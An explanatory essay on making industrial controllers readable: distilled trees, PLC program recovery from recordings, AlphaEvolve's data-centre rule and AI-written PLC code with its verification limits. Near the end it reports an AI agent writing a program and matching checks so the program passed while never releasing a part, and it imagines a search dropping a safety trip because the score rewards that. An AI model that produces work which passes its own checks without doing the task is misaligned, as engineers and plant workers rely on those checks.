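| Finding a key and opening a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −63 | −68 | −80 |
| Car in a valley | −99 | −97 | −111 |

Learning directly did much better than copying on two tasks and somewhat worse on two others. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The experiment also limited the trees to six questions per decision, so VIPER might have caught up with larger trees.

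The third method is the closest to factory work. In job-shop scheduling, each job must visit several machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "take the shortest operation first". *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which searches for a small program that switches between five such rules depending on the state of the factory. It changes the program's structure at random, tunes the numbers in each version, and keeps the best version. The table below shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

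| Method | 20 jobs, 20 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for each problem | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| Network that switches between rules | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| ProRL after 100 trials | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| ProRL after 10,000 trials | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Best network that builds schedules itself | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.7% | 3.9% |

The readable program clearly beat the network when both chose from the same five rules. The search took about 50 seconds for 100 trials and 22 minutes for 10,000. But the conventional solver was far better on the smaller problems, and a factory with an hour to spare should use it for those. ProRL also searched for a new program for each problem, so the results don't show how well a program found for one set of jobs would schedule another.

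A planner could read part of the result. One program uses "most work remaining first" if this condition holds:

```
1.00 + 0.79*LoadBalance - 0.84*MachinesFree + 1.20*OperationsReady
     - 0.84*JobBalance - 1.84*ShortestTimeBalance > 0
```

The planner would recognise the dispatching rule and could replace it with another. Explaining why the last number is 1.84 would be no easier than explaining a weight in a network, even though the condition has only six numbers and all but the first are attached to named quantities.

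### Should a readable program always replace the network?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, because trying to explain opaque ones perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field grew up on low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where one error hardly matters, whereas in high-stakes work a single error may be too many. It is unclear whether high-stakes work ever needs an opaque model, and the paper says that most people who use one have not tried to build an interpretable alternative.

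For controllers, this argument favours letting the distilled tree run the plant. If the network stayed in control and the tree were only shown on a screen, the screen could differ from what the controller was doing, as it did with Stuxnet, possibly in the unusual situation that made the technician look.

Lipton had earlier warned that a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network, which complicates Rudin's advice. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this warning to the trees VIPER produces. Anyone can look up which conditions led one of these trees to an action, but people can't work through the deep trees by hand.

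The two positions are compatible, because Rudin's concerns which model should make the decision and Lipton's concerns which models deserve to be called interpretable. Whether to replace a particular network then depends on two measurements: how much performance the program loses, and whether the people who maintain it can use it. A one-condition program loses no performance on the cart and pole. The tree for the running robot loses 4% and is also unreadable, so wrapping that network in a few rungs would probably help the technicians more than replacing it.

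Researchers have measured the first quantity thousands of times but have rarely measured the second. Kohler and colleagues' proxy measures agree with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than equations, but those studies tested classifiers, not controllers. Hu and colleagues leave human tests of DiPRL to future work, and warn that people may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable. In the ProRL work, ChatGPT explained a program in words, which doesn't show whether a factory planner would understand it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) is an exception, with a survey that asked people to pick a formula's output from several choices and to judge how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

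Participants in the ladder-logic study by Fronchetti and colleagues got about 15% of the exercises wrong with only one or two rungs to read. A tree with 384 questions would give readers many more opportunities for error. It would be useful to time technicians as they look for a fault in a distilled controller, then ask them to make a change and predict its effect.

### Readable rules need readable inputs

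The racing-game formula is about as simple as a policy can be. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and uses the total to steer. But the inputs are the colour values of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, so there are 1,425 weights. The formula isn't readable despite its simple form, because a large weight on the blueness of one pixel means nothing to a driver.

VIPER's Pong tree avoids this because it tests the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The original network worked from the screen image, and separate software extracted those quantities for the tree. Kohler and colleagues likewise gave their Atari policies lists of objects instead of pixels. ProRL's five measures of a factory's state came from earlier research on scheduling. In each case, people chose which inputs the program could use before any learning began.

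Baugh and colleagues let the network learn its own inputs for the corridor task. One resulting rule is to move forward if a_2 is true and a_1 is not. Software can work out a possible definition of a_2 in terms of what is in the squares ahead, but a reader has to look it up and then think of a name for it. The corridor has only nine squares to consider.

Many industrial plants are in a better position, since their sensors already measure named quantities such as temperature or level. Even there, some inputs may be calculated. Hein and Labisch's reactor has no instrument for the mass of polymer in the tank or the heat of the reaction, so a mathematical model estimates them from other measurements. An engineer who wants to understand the equation's output may have to check those estimates too.

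Cameras are the hardest case. Take a press that must stop when a hand is in the way:

```
PressRun := RunRequest AND GuardClosed AND NOT HandPresent;
```

Any electrician could read this line. RunRequest comes from a button and GuardClosed from a switch, and a technician can test both with a meter. HandPresent comes from a network that processes perhaps a million pixels. If the press stops with nobody near it, the technician can see from the live display that HandPresent is on and from the camera image that it shouldn't be, but the reason it is on lies in the network's weights.

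## Recovering a readable program from a controller's recorded behaviour

DAgger needs more than recordings, but the owners of an old plant may have nothing else. The PLC still works, and years of its inputs and outputs are on file, but they have no readable copy of its program. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) explains that the source code may be lost, or may survive only in compiled form or inside a manufacturer's software. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports that several state-owned operators classify their code as confidential and don't share it even with security contractors. Some suppliers also keep the core logic secret from the plants that run it.

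Anyone who wants to replace such a PLC, or check it for tampering, has to work out the program from its behaviour. This is the harder direction even for relays. *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) says that finding a circuit that operates as required is generally more difficult than determining how a given circuit operates. Chang and Khan gave a language model the task of working out a PLC's program from its behaviour. If that works for a PLC whose program is missing, it might also work for a learned controller, which never had a readable program.

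### From a recording to Structured Text

Each recording in the study is a table of 4,000 scans, with one row per scan and a column for every input and output. At 100 milliseconds per scan, it covers 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The method, Trace2ST, has four steps:

1. Software compresses the table into a summary of 7 to 20 kilobytes. The summary contains the range of each variable, examples of moments when an output changed, and the full rows around rare events. It also contains hints, such as a constant delay between an input and an output, which suggests a timer.
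2. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes a Structured Text program with the same inputs and outputs.
3. An interpreter feeds the recorded inputs to the program, scan by scan, and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.
4. The model gets back a score for each output and up to four excerpts in which the two differ, and revises the program.

The model can request at most three checks per program, and a program that doesn't compile uses one up. It never sees the original.

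All the scores depend on the interpreter, so Chang and Khan compared it with MATIEC, the compiler behind OpenPLC. The two agreed on every scan in 135 of 144 comparisons. In the other nine, they differed because one converts times to numbers in seconds and the other in milliseconds, a choice the IEC standard leaves to manufacturers. A correctly recovered program could therefore convert times wrongly by a factor of 1,000 on another make of PLC.

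### Forty-seven programs

Chang and Khan tested the method on 47 programs from two public collections. Some were small utilities, such as a traffic light or an alarm, and 30 were interlock programs. The table gives the share of scans on which every output matched the original program's.

| Inputs | Average agreement | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| The recording that the model worked from | 96.5% | 43 of 47 |
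| New random inputs of the same kind | 94.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Inputs designed to reach rare behaviour | 83.2% | 12 of 47 |

Some test inputs, such as those that reset the controller after a fault or drive a counter to its maximum, revealed errors in several recovered programs that had looked finished. One recovered pulse generator reproduced its recording perfectly but matched the original on only 13% of scans under these inputs.

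According to the model's working notes, most of the unexplained scans were due to behaviour missing from the recording, such as a counter that never reached its limit. A gap of this kind caused errors in a trial on a simulated controller. The recording established only a minimum duration for one timer, so the recovered program used 1 second instead of the original 1.5, and agreement on new inputs was 70%.

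To test this explanation, Chang and Khan took the 31 programs that had made errors on the rare-behaviour inputs. They gave new sessions of the model the original recording and one extra recording made with such inputs. On a further set of rare-behaviour inputs, average agreement rose from 80% to 98% and the number of exact matches rose from 1 to 20. Only one program got worse. This is good evidence that the model had lacked information rather than ability. But both sets of inputs came from the same design, so any branch that the design doesn't reach would remain untested.

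The collections are public, so the model might have reproduced the programs from its training data. To test this, Chang and Khan changed the behaviour of ten programs but kept their names. The recovered programs matched the altered versions on 98% of scans and the originals on 41%, so recall is an unlikely explanation.

Making the extra recordings requires experimenting on a controller. This isn't normally possible in a running plant, but Zhou and colleagues say operators usually give security contractors a test facility with the same PLC logic.

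### Why one timer becomes thirty states

Before language models, the usual approach was automata learning, which describes a controller as a set of states with rules for moving between them. When only recordings are available, the algorithm starts with a separate state for almost every moment, then repeatedly merges states when nothing in the recordings shows that they differ.

Suppose a fan should start once a sensor has been on for 3 seconds. In Structured Text, this takes one timer:

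```
Delay(IN := Sensor, PT := T#3s);
Fan := Delay.Q;
```

An ordinary state machine has no clock, so it can track time only by moving to a new state on every scan. The 3 seconds therefore become 30 states. A second, independent 3-second timer could raise the number to 30 × 30 = 900. One program in the study became a machine with 5,512 states.

The recording must also contain examples for each state. If the sensor sometimes turns off after 1.7 seconds in the plant but never did so in the recording, the data don't show where the machine should go from its seventeenth state. In such cases, the learner in the study used the most frequent output for that input. It matched 97% of the scans in the recordings but only 40% on new random inputs, where the language model matched 94%. An extra recording of rare behaviour helped the learner far less than the language model, raising the learner's agreement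 on such inputs from 34% to 44%.

Chang and Khan used a textbook automata learner without timers, so the language model's advantage may come partly from writing in a notation that already has a timer. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show automata learning to be ineffective. In *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers*, Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that learns state machines with timers, but it has to choose inputs and observe the responses, so it can't work from old recordings alone.

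### Real measurements from a water-treatment testbed

Recordings from a plant are less tidy than those from an interpreter, so Chang and Khan also used data from the HAI testbed. *HAI 1.0*, by Shin, Lee and colleagues, describes how the testbed joins a turbine, a boiler and a water-treatment system through a simulator. A Siemens PLC controls the water-treatment system. The model wrote rules for a pump and a valve from 24 hours of measurements taken once a second.

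The recovered pump rule switches the pump off when the load on the simulated power plant is too high and back on only when the load has fallen well below that point. The command then moves gradually towards its new target, which amounts to this line:

```
PumpCommand := PumpCommand + 0.05*(Target - PumpCommand);
```

The command covers 5% of the remaining distance every second, so after 20 seconds it has covered about 64% of the original distance. A process engineer could read this and predict the effect of changing the 0.05.

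On 64 hours of unseen data, the recovered rules scored an R² of 0.995 for the pump and 0.997 for the valve, where 1 means the calculated and recorded curves coincide. Rules the researchers had worked out by hand scored 0.992 and 0.984.

The unseen data included one attack on these devices, in which the pump ran for 96 seconds while the recovered program would have kept it off. An alarm based on this difference caught the attack and raised 12 false alarms in 64 hours, compared with 489 for an alarm based on a fixed normal range for the raw signal. But the attack caused only the eighth-largest difference among 3,839 one-minute periods, and one attack is little evidence of how many others the alarm would catch. All 12 false alarms occurred when the load was close to a switching point, perhaps because the PLC uses a signal missing from the records.

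### The pressure trip that never fired

A score of 0.995 mostly measures normal operation, and so does 94% agreement. Consider an invented program for a heated vessel. It heats below 150 °C, but a pressure above 8 bar trips the heater, which then stays off until somebody presses Reset:

```
Tripped := Pressure > 8.0 OR (Tripped AND NOT Reset);
Heater  := Temperature < 150.0 AND NOT Tripped;
```

The latch follows normal practice, since HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that trips shouldn't reset themselves without a good reason. In the recording, the pressure stays between 4 and 6 bar. The simplest program that reproduces it exactly is:

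```
Heater := Temperature < 150.0;
```

| Situation | In the recording | Original heater | Recovered heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 °C, 5 bar | Yes | On | On |
| 155 °C, 6 bar | Yes | Off | Off |
| 140 °C, 9 bar | No | Off | On |
| 140 °C, 7 bar, after a trip without a reset | No | Off | On |

If a blocked outlet pushes the pressure to 9 bar, the recovered program keeps heating. The agreement score would barely reflect this, because even if the trip had been active for 10 minutes in a year, the two programs would agree on 99.998% of that year's scans.

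*Process Mining of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2019) recommends recording until the log is a representative sample of the controller's behaviour. This is hard to achieve for a safety function. HSE uses the term "low demand" for safety systems that have to act no more than once a year. If a trip fires once a year on average, at random times, a recording of 6 minutes and 40 seconds has about a 1 in 79,000 chance of including one, and a year-long recording has a 37% chance of missing it.

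Chivilikhin, Patil and colleagues (2020) ran into a milder version of the problem in an earlier project, *Automatic State Machine Reconstruction from Legacy Programmable Logic Controller*. They used six recorded runs to rebuild the controller of a small laboratory machine that picks up workpieces and swings them across. The new controller worked in simulation, but none of its transitions required anyone to press the start button, because operators had always released it by the time the recorded outputs changed. Their algorithm also treats any unrecorded transition as an instruction to stay in the same state, which would leave the heater on in the case of the heated vessel.

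Chivilikhin and colleagues suggest running the new controller in shadow mode beside the old one and rebuilding it whenever their outputs differ. This would catch common mistakes within days, but, like a recording, it can't reveal a mistake in the trip logic until the trip fires. Plants do test their safety functions regularly, and recordings made during those tests would contain the trip.

Readability also helps here, because an engineer can see that the recovered heater line uses neither Pressure nor Reset, although the PLC receives both, and can ask what they are for. This clue disappears if the program also uses the pressure for something else.

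Written safety rules are a more dependable check. The 30 interlock programs came with 275 rules, 201 of them about safety. In the test runs, the original programs satisfied 273 rules, those recovered from one recording satisfied 250, and those recovered with the extra recording satisfied 271. The two breaches in the originals were real faults, which a perfect copy would reproduce. One let an operator set a capacity below the number of items already counted.

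Those figures cover only the inputs tried. Given the rule "above 8 bar, the heater is off", the tools that proved the pool pump's properties would detect that the trip was missing, even if it had never fired. But the lost program may have been the only written record of that rule.

### Does a learned controller have a short program to find?

People wrote all 47 originals, and each was compact, so there was always a compact program for the model to recover. The 30 interlock programs also share a basic structure, and Chang and Khan estimate that they represent only five to eight families. The water-treatment PLC is a conventional controller as well. Zhou and colleagues, who recover formulas from PLC records by a different method, explicitly assume that each operating mode follows a succinct equation. They exclude logic that depends on stored states or has dozens of branches.

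A learned policy may have no short equivalent program. Twenty on/off inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and a controller's output can be on or off for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible controllers. At eight bits per character, there are at most 2^8,000 programs of 1,000 characters, so nearly all of the possible controllers have no program that short. *The VLSI Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Kramer and van Leeuwen, 1984) cites Claude Shannon's corresponding theorem for circuits, which shows that some functions of n inputs need around 2^n/n logic gates, or about 52,000 for twenty inputs.

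Training doesn't pick controllers at random, so the theorem can't answer the question for a particular network. CERN's cooling network is already a short program in one sense, because 284 numbers and a few loops describe it completely. But engineers need a program that is also short when written in terms they recognise, such as temperatures, limits and timers.

A readable program sometimes exists even when the controller looks very complicated. *dtControl* (2020) describes a computed room-temperature controller stored as a table of 26,244 situations. A decision tree that copied the table exactly needed 2,703 questions. But in many situations several actions were equally acceptable, and when the software could choose among them, it found a tree with three questions. Trace2ST scores programs by how closely they match the recorded outputs, so it would favour programs that reproduce a learned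 controller's arbitrary choices along with the important ones. Scoring programs by how well they run a simulated plant might produce a much shorter one.

Allowing a small loss of performance can shorten a program further. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a slippery hillside without hitting an obstacle. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out situations that don't affect the result reduces it to 21, and accepting a chance of success up to 0.001 lower reduces it to five. The last reduction removes branches that rarely matter, which in a plant could include the pressure trip. Kinská and colleagues check the loss against a mathematical model of the robot, but a plant's records don't provide such a model. A loss of 0.001 also matters for safety, because it is the most that SIL 3 allows.

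Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small networks on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers, then tried to convert what the networks had learned into Python automatically. This worked for 32 tasks and failed for the other 30, even though simple programs for such tasks were already known and the researchers had kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly. They could also examine the networks' internal values, which a recording of a controller's behaviour doesn't contain.

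Chang and Khan didn't test Trace2ST on a learned controller. Evidence would be easier to collect than for an old PLC, because engineers can run a copy of the network on any inputs, including a pressure of 9 bar, without endangering the plant. If agreement stayed low after thousands of such trials, they would know that missing evidence wasn't the main problem, but not whether the model had overlooked a short program or no short program existed.

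## Readable control code written by AI: Google's scheduler and plant logic

Chang and Khan gave a language model recordings to match. An AI system can also write control code with no original to copy, as long as there is a way to evaluate the result. An AI-written rule has helped assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres since at least May 2024, and automation companies are building similar tools for industrial plants. In these cases, the AI system only writes the program, and no learned weights run the equipment.

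### How AlphaEvolve searches for a program

Google's rule came from AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by trial and selection. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Software picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as examples.
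2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes an edit, consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
3. Software applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new version.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the better versions become starting points for further edits.

Siemens's search for reactor equations worked similarly but made random changes, whereas a language model can propose edits a programmer might try. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Bad proposals do little harm because the search discards those that score badly.

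The method works only if a computer can score the results, so Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that need manual experiments. The user typically provides the evaluation function, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and the search can't correct a bad definition of success.

### A one-line rule for Google's machines

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns each new job to a machine. Every job needs processing capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever it has left of the other is stranded, because no new job can use it.

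AlphaEvolve found a function that scores each machine for a given job. With shorter names, it is:

```
c = CPU the job needs / CPU free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

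| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |

Machine A gets the job and still has room for another of the same kind. Machine B would have had plenty of memory left but only one core. The difference in their scores comes mostly from the last two terms, which add up to 2 when the job takes the same share of CPU and memory, and more as the shares move apart.

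The search started from Borg's existing rule. Google scored the candidates in a simulator loaded with past snapshots of jobs and machines, then tested the new rule on recent data that the search hadn't used. The new rule beat the old one, so Google deployed it across its fleet, where measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google hasn't published the old rule alongside these results, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was to beat.

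Borg also wraps the function by first working out which machines can run the job, so the function only ranks those. A bad score could waste capacity, but it couldn't make Borg put a job on a machine without room for it.

### Why Google chose code over a neural network

Google preferred this code to deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to do the ranking. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They call these qualities essential for such an important system.

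This is the closest modern parallel to Hydra-matic's choice of the ladder machine in 1971, and it has a similar weakness as evidence. The 084 differed from its rivals in more than notation, and Google's code performed better as well as being easier to read. Because Google didn't have to give up any capacity to get readable code, its choice doesn't show how much it would have given up. Novikov and colleagues also publish no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative and no example of an engineer using the code to find a fault.

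In another project, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips. It wrote the change in Verilog, the language chip designers use, so the designers could check the proposal themselves. Novikov and colleagues expect this to build trust. Emmett had made much the same case for ladder diagrams.

### Short code that gives no reason

The Borg function is easy to calculate, but why it has this form is harder to explain. Take a third machine, C, with 40 cores and 160 GB free. Both shares are 0.1, so its score is −2.2 and it beats machine A. Between two equally balanced machines, the emptier one always scores higher. Best fit, a common packing rule, instead fills the tightest space first, which keeps large spaces open for large jobs. Perhaps the emptier machine is a better choice for Google's mix of jobs, but neither the function nor the paper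 includes an explanation.

The published variable names make this easier to misread. In the original, c is named `cpu_residual`, which suggests the share of CPU left over, but the line calculates the share the job takes. A reader who trusted the name would conclude that the fuller of two balanced machines wins.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested whether experts can explain rules of this kind. They studied rules from FunSearch and a related system, not the Borg function. The task was to pack items into as few bins as possible without knowing what would arrive next. Under their strict definition, a rule is interpretable only if people can quickly and accurately work out what it will do.

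One FunSearch rule, for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100, is a list of about ten conditions. Removing half of them changes no decisions and leaves a fairly simple rule. It puts an item in a bin if that leaves a gap of 7 or less, and otherwise looks for a bin where the gap would be more than 21. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so nothing could fill a gap of 12, for example.

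A second FunSearch rule, for a different mix of items, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin from squares and cubes, then subtracts the score of the bin listed just before it. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions with those of a known rule, item by item, to work out what it did. They found that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, apart from perfect fits, although the number 20 doesn't appear in the code. They conclude that they had to study the rule much as they would have studied a black box.

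They then wrote their own version of the idea:

```
IF a bin would have a gap of at most a      THEN use the tightest fit
ELSE IF a bin would have a gap of at least b THEN use the first such bin
ELSE open a new bin
```

For the first set of items, with a = 5 and b = 24, it used 0.71% fewer bins than the FunSearch rule and 2.71% fewer than best fit. A variant also slightly beat the harder rule on that rule's own items. Tuning the two thresholds took minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped. An evolved program can therefore be a useful clue, even if a person then replaces it with a clearer one.

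Asking for an explanation along with the code may not be enough. Evolution of Heuristics, a related system, develops a written description with each program, but Herrmann and Pallez found its rule largely hard to explain too.

Without a reason, engineers also find it hard to tell where a rule will stop working. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, evolved rules for deciding which item to delete from a full cache, a store of recently used data. They offer such code as a safer and more interpretable alternative to neural networks. One rule begins like this, and the cache deletes the item with the lowest score:

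```
score = 20*accesses - age/300 - size/500
```

Anyone can work out that one more access adds 20 points, but the numbers 20, 300 and 500 came from a search on one recording of cache requests, and nothing explains them. The rule beat all the conventional methods in the comparison on 48% of the recordings in the same collection, but an engineer couldn't tell from the code whether it would do so on a new workload. Herrmann and Pallez found similar limits in the packing rules when the mix of items changed. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), an earlier benchmark of five such rules, had also found them.

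A technician can read the Borg function and see what the rule does, which is enough to trace a decision. An engineer who wants to change the rule or use it elsewhere also needs to know why it works.

### From a written description to plant logic

For a large plant, contractors usually describe the required control logic in prose. Their document, called a control narrative, can run from 5 to more than 500 pages, and control engineers turn it into code. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, give the example of a fertiliser reactor that may receive acid only while it is between 20% and 90% full. In Structured Text, that could be:

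```
AcidAllowed := Level > 20.0 AND Level < 90.0;
```

Spec2Control, a system from ABB, automates the translation. It splits the narrative into sections, and a language model picks a standard control strategy for each one. The model then selects function blocks from a tested library, connects them and sets their alarm limits. Conventional software lays out the result as a diagram, which an engineer can check and correct in the usual editor.

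Koziolek and colleagues tested the system on narratives for ten plants, including a refinery and a paper mill, with 65 sections in total. Customers' narratives are confidential, so a language model wrote these from textbook descriptions and plant diagrams, and experienced engineers checked them. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right strategy every time, made 98.6% of the required connections, and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly.

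These scores leave out glue logic, Koziolek and colleagues' term for the Boolean conditions, timers and arithmetic between the blocks. It can be written in many valid ways, so they couldn't compare it automatically with their reference diagrams. But it includes interlocks, and they describe it as especially hard to check. They report that the model turned the narratives' interlock sentences into correct expressions but give no error rate. Where the test library had no suitable block for a safety feature, such as a permitted range, the model sometimes invented its own logic or left the feature out. Nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant.

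The headline saving of 94–96% of engineering time also needs a correction. It compares writing a diagram by hand with five minutes of fixing obvious errors, and leaves out the time needed to check that the logic does the right thing. Their median estimate for that check is 42.8 minutes per section. Adding it to both sides gives:

| Work on one section | Engineer writes it | Spec2Control writes it |
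|---|---|---|
| Writing | 86–128 min | 0 min |
| Fixing obvious errors | Included above | 5 min |
| Checking the logic | 43 min | 43 min |
| Total | 128–171 min | 48 min |

The saving is then 63–72%. That would still be valuable, but the table contains only estimates, because Koziolek and colleagues didn't time engineers doing the work. The estimates also assume that checking AI-written logic takes no longer than checking a colleague's.

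ABB is turning Spec2Control into a commercial product. In trials on customer projects, including a desalination plant, the team had to write a separate set of prompts for each function-block library, and could do so only after interviewing experienced engineers. The engineers liked the results partly because the diagrams used a notation they knew.

### Earlier systems and harder tests

Two systems from 2024 laid the groundwork by feeding the results of checks back to the language model. LLM4PLC uses a compiler, a grammar checker and a formal verification tool, and a user guides the corrections. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that this raised success on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC automates the whole loop, with separate AI agents for planning, writing, debugging and verifying. On a set of only 23 tasks, it produced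 verifiable code for 68% of the easy ones and 42.3% of the medium ones.

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC on 117 small tasks with seven newer language models. A program passed if a verifier proved at least 80% of its required properties, so a passing program could still violate others. On average, LLM4PLC passed 30.2% of the tasks, Agents4PLC 63.9% and their own system, SemaPLC, 72.6%.

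SemaPLC also runs each program on a test controller with chosen inputs, and any later edit cancels the earlier results. This matters most when new code has to fit into an existing project. Tu and colleagues adapted 65 such tasks from the Spec2Control narratives and compared the programs' outputs with those of hidden reference programs. SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100, and the best of the older systems scored 31.4. In one task, a controller needed a setting of 500 when the flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The logic from Agents4PLC amounted to this:

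```
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setting := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow          THEN Setting := 500;  END_IF;
```

If both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first and the setting is wrong. The code compiles, and a reviewer can find the mistake in seconds, but only if they know which condition has priority.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected AI-written programs to simulated equipment, where a gripper takes time to close and a part can be left behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard cases, it broke a safety rule in 32% of runs that involved moving parts from one machine to another and 65% of runs that involved positioning and motion. Adding the checking loops of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC or SemaPLC did not consistently improve the results. Hand-checked reference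 programs completed every case safely, so the tasks were possible, and newer models may well do better.

Companies are using such tools anyway. Tu and colleagues work at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, which has built SemaPLC into its engineering software. PLC development time fell by 45% on average, according to internal reports from several projects. KUKA's engineers run the language models on the company's own computers to keep plant data confidential. Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R also sell AI assistants for PLC programming, but Kersting and Benndorf point out that these products lack controlled evaluation data.

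### More code than engineers can review

Once an engineer has loaded it, AI-written code behaves like any other PLC program. It doesn't change when somebody retrains the language model. Technicians can trace it on the live display, and software can compare it with a stored copy or prove properties of it. Engineers can also refuse to load it. In Kersting and Benndorf's assistant, the AI can advise and write code, but an engineer must start each compilation and confirm each transfer to the PLC.

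These advantages depend on someone having time to review the code. Spec2Control took about an hour per narrative, or roughly nine minutes per section. A person would need an estimated 43 minutes to check each section. One copy running around the clock would produce about 156 sections a day, enough to keep 14 engineers reviewing full-time. A company could slow the software to match its reviewers, but the project could then move only as fast as they could review.

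Reviewers also have to stay alert when most of the code is right. The five alarm errors affected at most five of the 65 sections, so a reviewer checking the alarms would have found nothing wrong in at least 60. Participants in the study by Fronchetti and colleagues made mistakes with ladder programs even though the programs were short and they knew they were being tested.

Longer programs make this worse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with a reference after every scan. When the models wrote the code directly, 87% of programs passed on tasks with reference solutions of up to 20 lines, but only 49% did when the reference was longer than 80 lines. Some faults are also brief. One program was supposed to store four bits and move them along one place whenever a new bit arrived:

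```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

In this order, the new bit is copied into all four places at once. If all four bits are 1 and a 0 arrives, the result is 0000 instead of 0111. Reversing the order of the lines fixes this, much as the order of the rungs decided whether the parts counter worked. In the test, the outputs were wrong for only two scans before a reset hid the error. Chen and colleagues calculated that checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs.

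### When the check is wrong too

Automatic checks can take over part of the review, but somebody has to write them correctly. PLC engineers found faulty checks in 43 of the 117 tasks they audited for Tu and colleagues. The faults included wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program. The verifier also neither proved nor disproved any of the 174 properties for programs with timers, which are common in plant logic.

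An AI system that writes both the program and its checks can make the same mistake twice. In one PLCWorld task, a machine had to release a part onto a receiver, which could confirm receipt only after the release. Agents4PLC wrote a program that waited for the confirmation before releasing the part, along with checks that required this order. The program passed those checks but never released anything. The old version of the pool-pump checker likewise approved a pump that never ran. A shared misunderstanding would be less likely if a different person or team wrote the checks, though both could still misread the same ambiguous narrative.

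Some of the necessary knowledge may not be in any document. Kersting and Benndorf tried their assistant on a small sorting machine and gave it the list of signals and the existing programs. They still had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the conveyor ran.

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so a faulty check can lead it to favor bad code. Suppose engineers evolve a program for the heated vessel from the previous section and score it on energy use and temperature. If the pressure never rises above 8 bar in the simulator, versions with and without the pressure trip score the same. If the engineers also reward short code, the version without the trip wins. Writing a good evaluation function can take a long time. Experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking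 and Sensemaking* (2026).

Google had unusually good conditions for its scheduling rule. It had detailed records and a simulator that later measurements confirmed, and mistakes would have wasted computing capacity rather than injured someone. The rule also needed only four numbers, all with obvious meanings. A program that has to spot a hand in a press has no such inputs. Engineers could score candidate programs on labelled photographs, but nobody knows a short program that spots hands well. An AI system could write the code that trains a network for the job, but the press would then depend on learned weights again.
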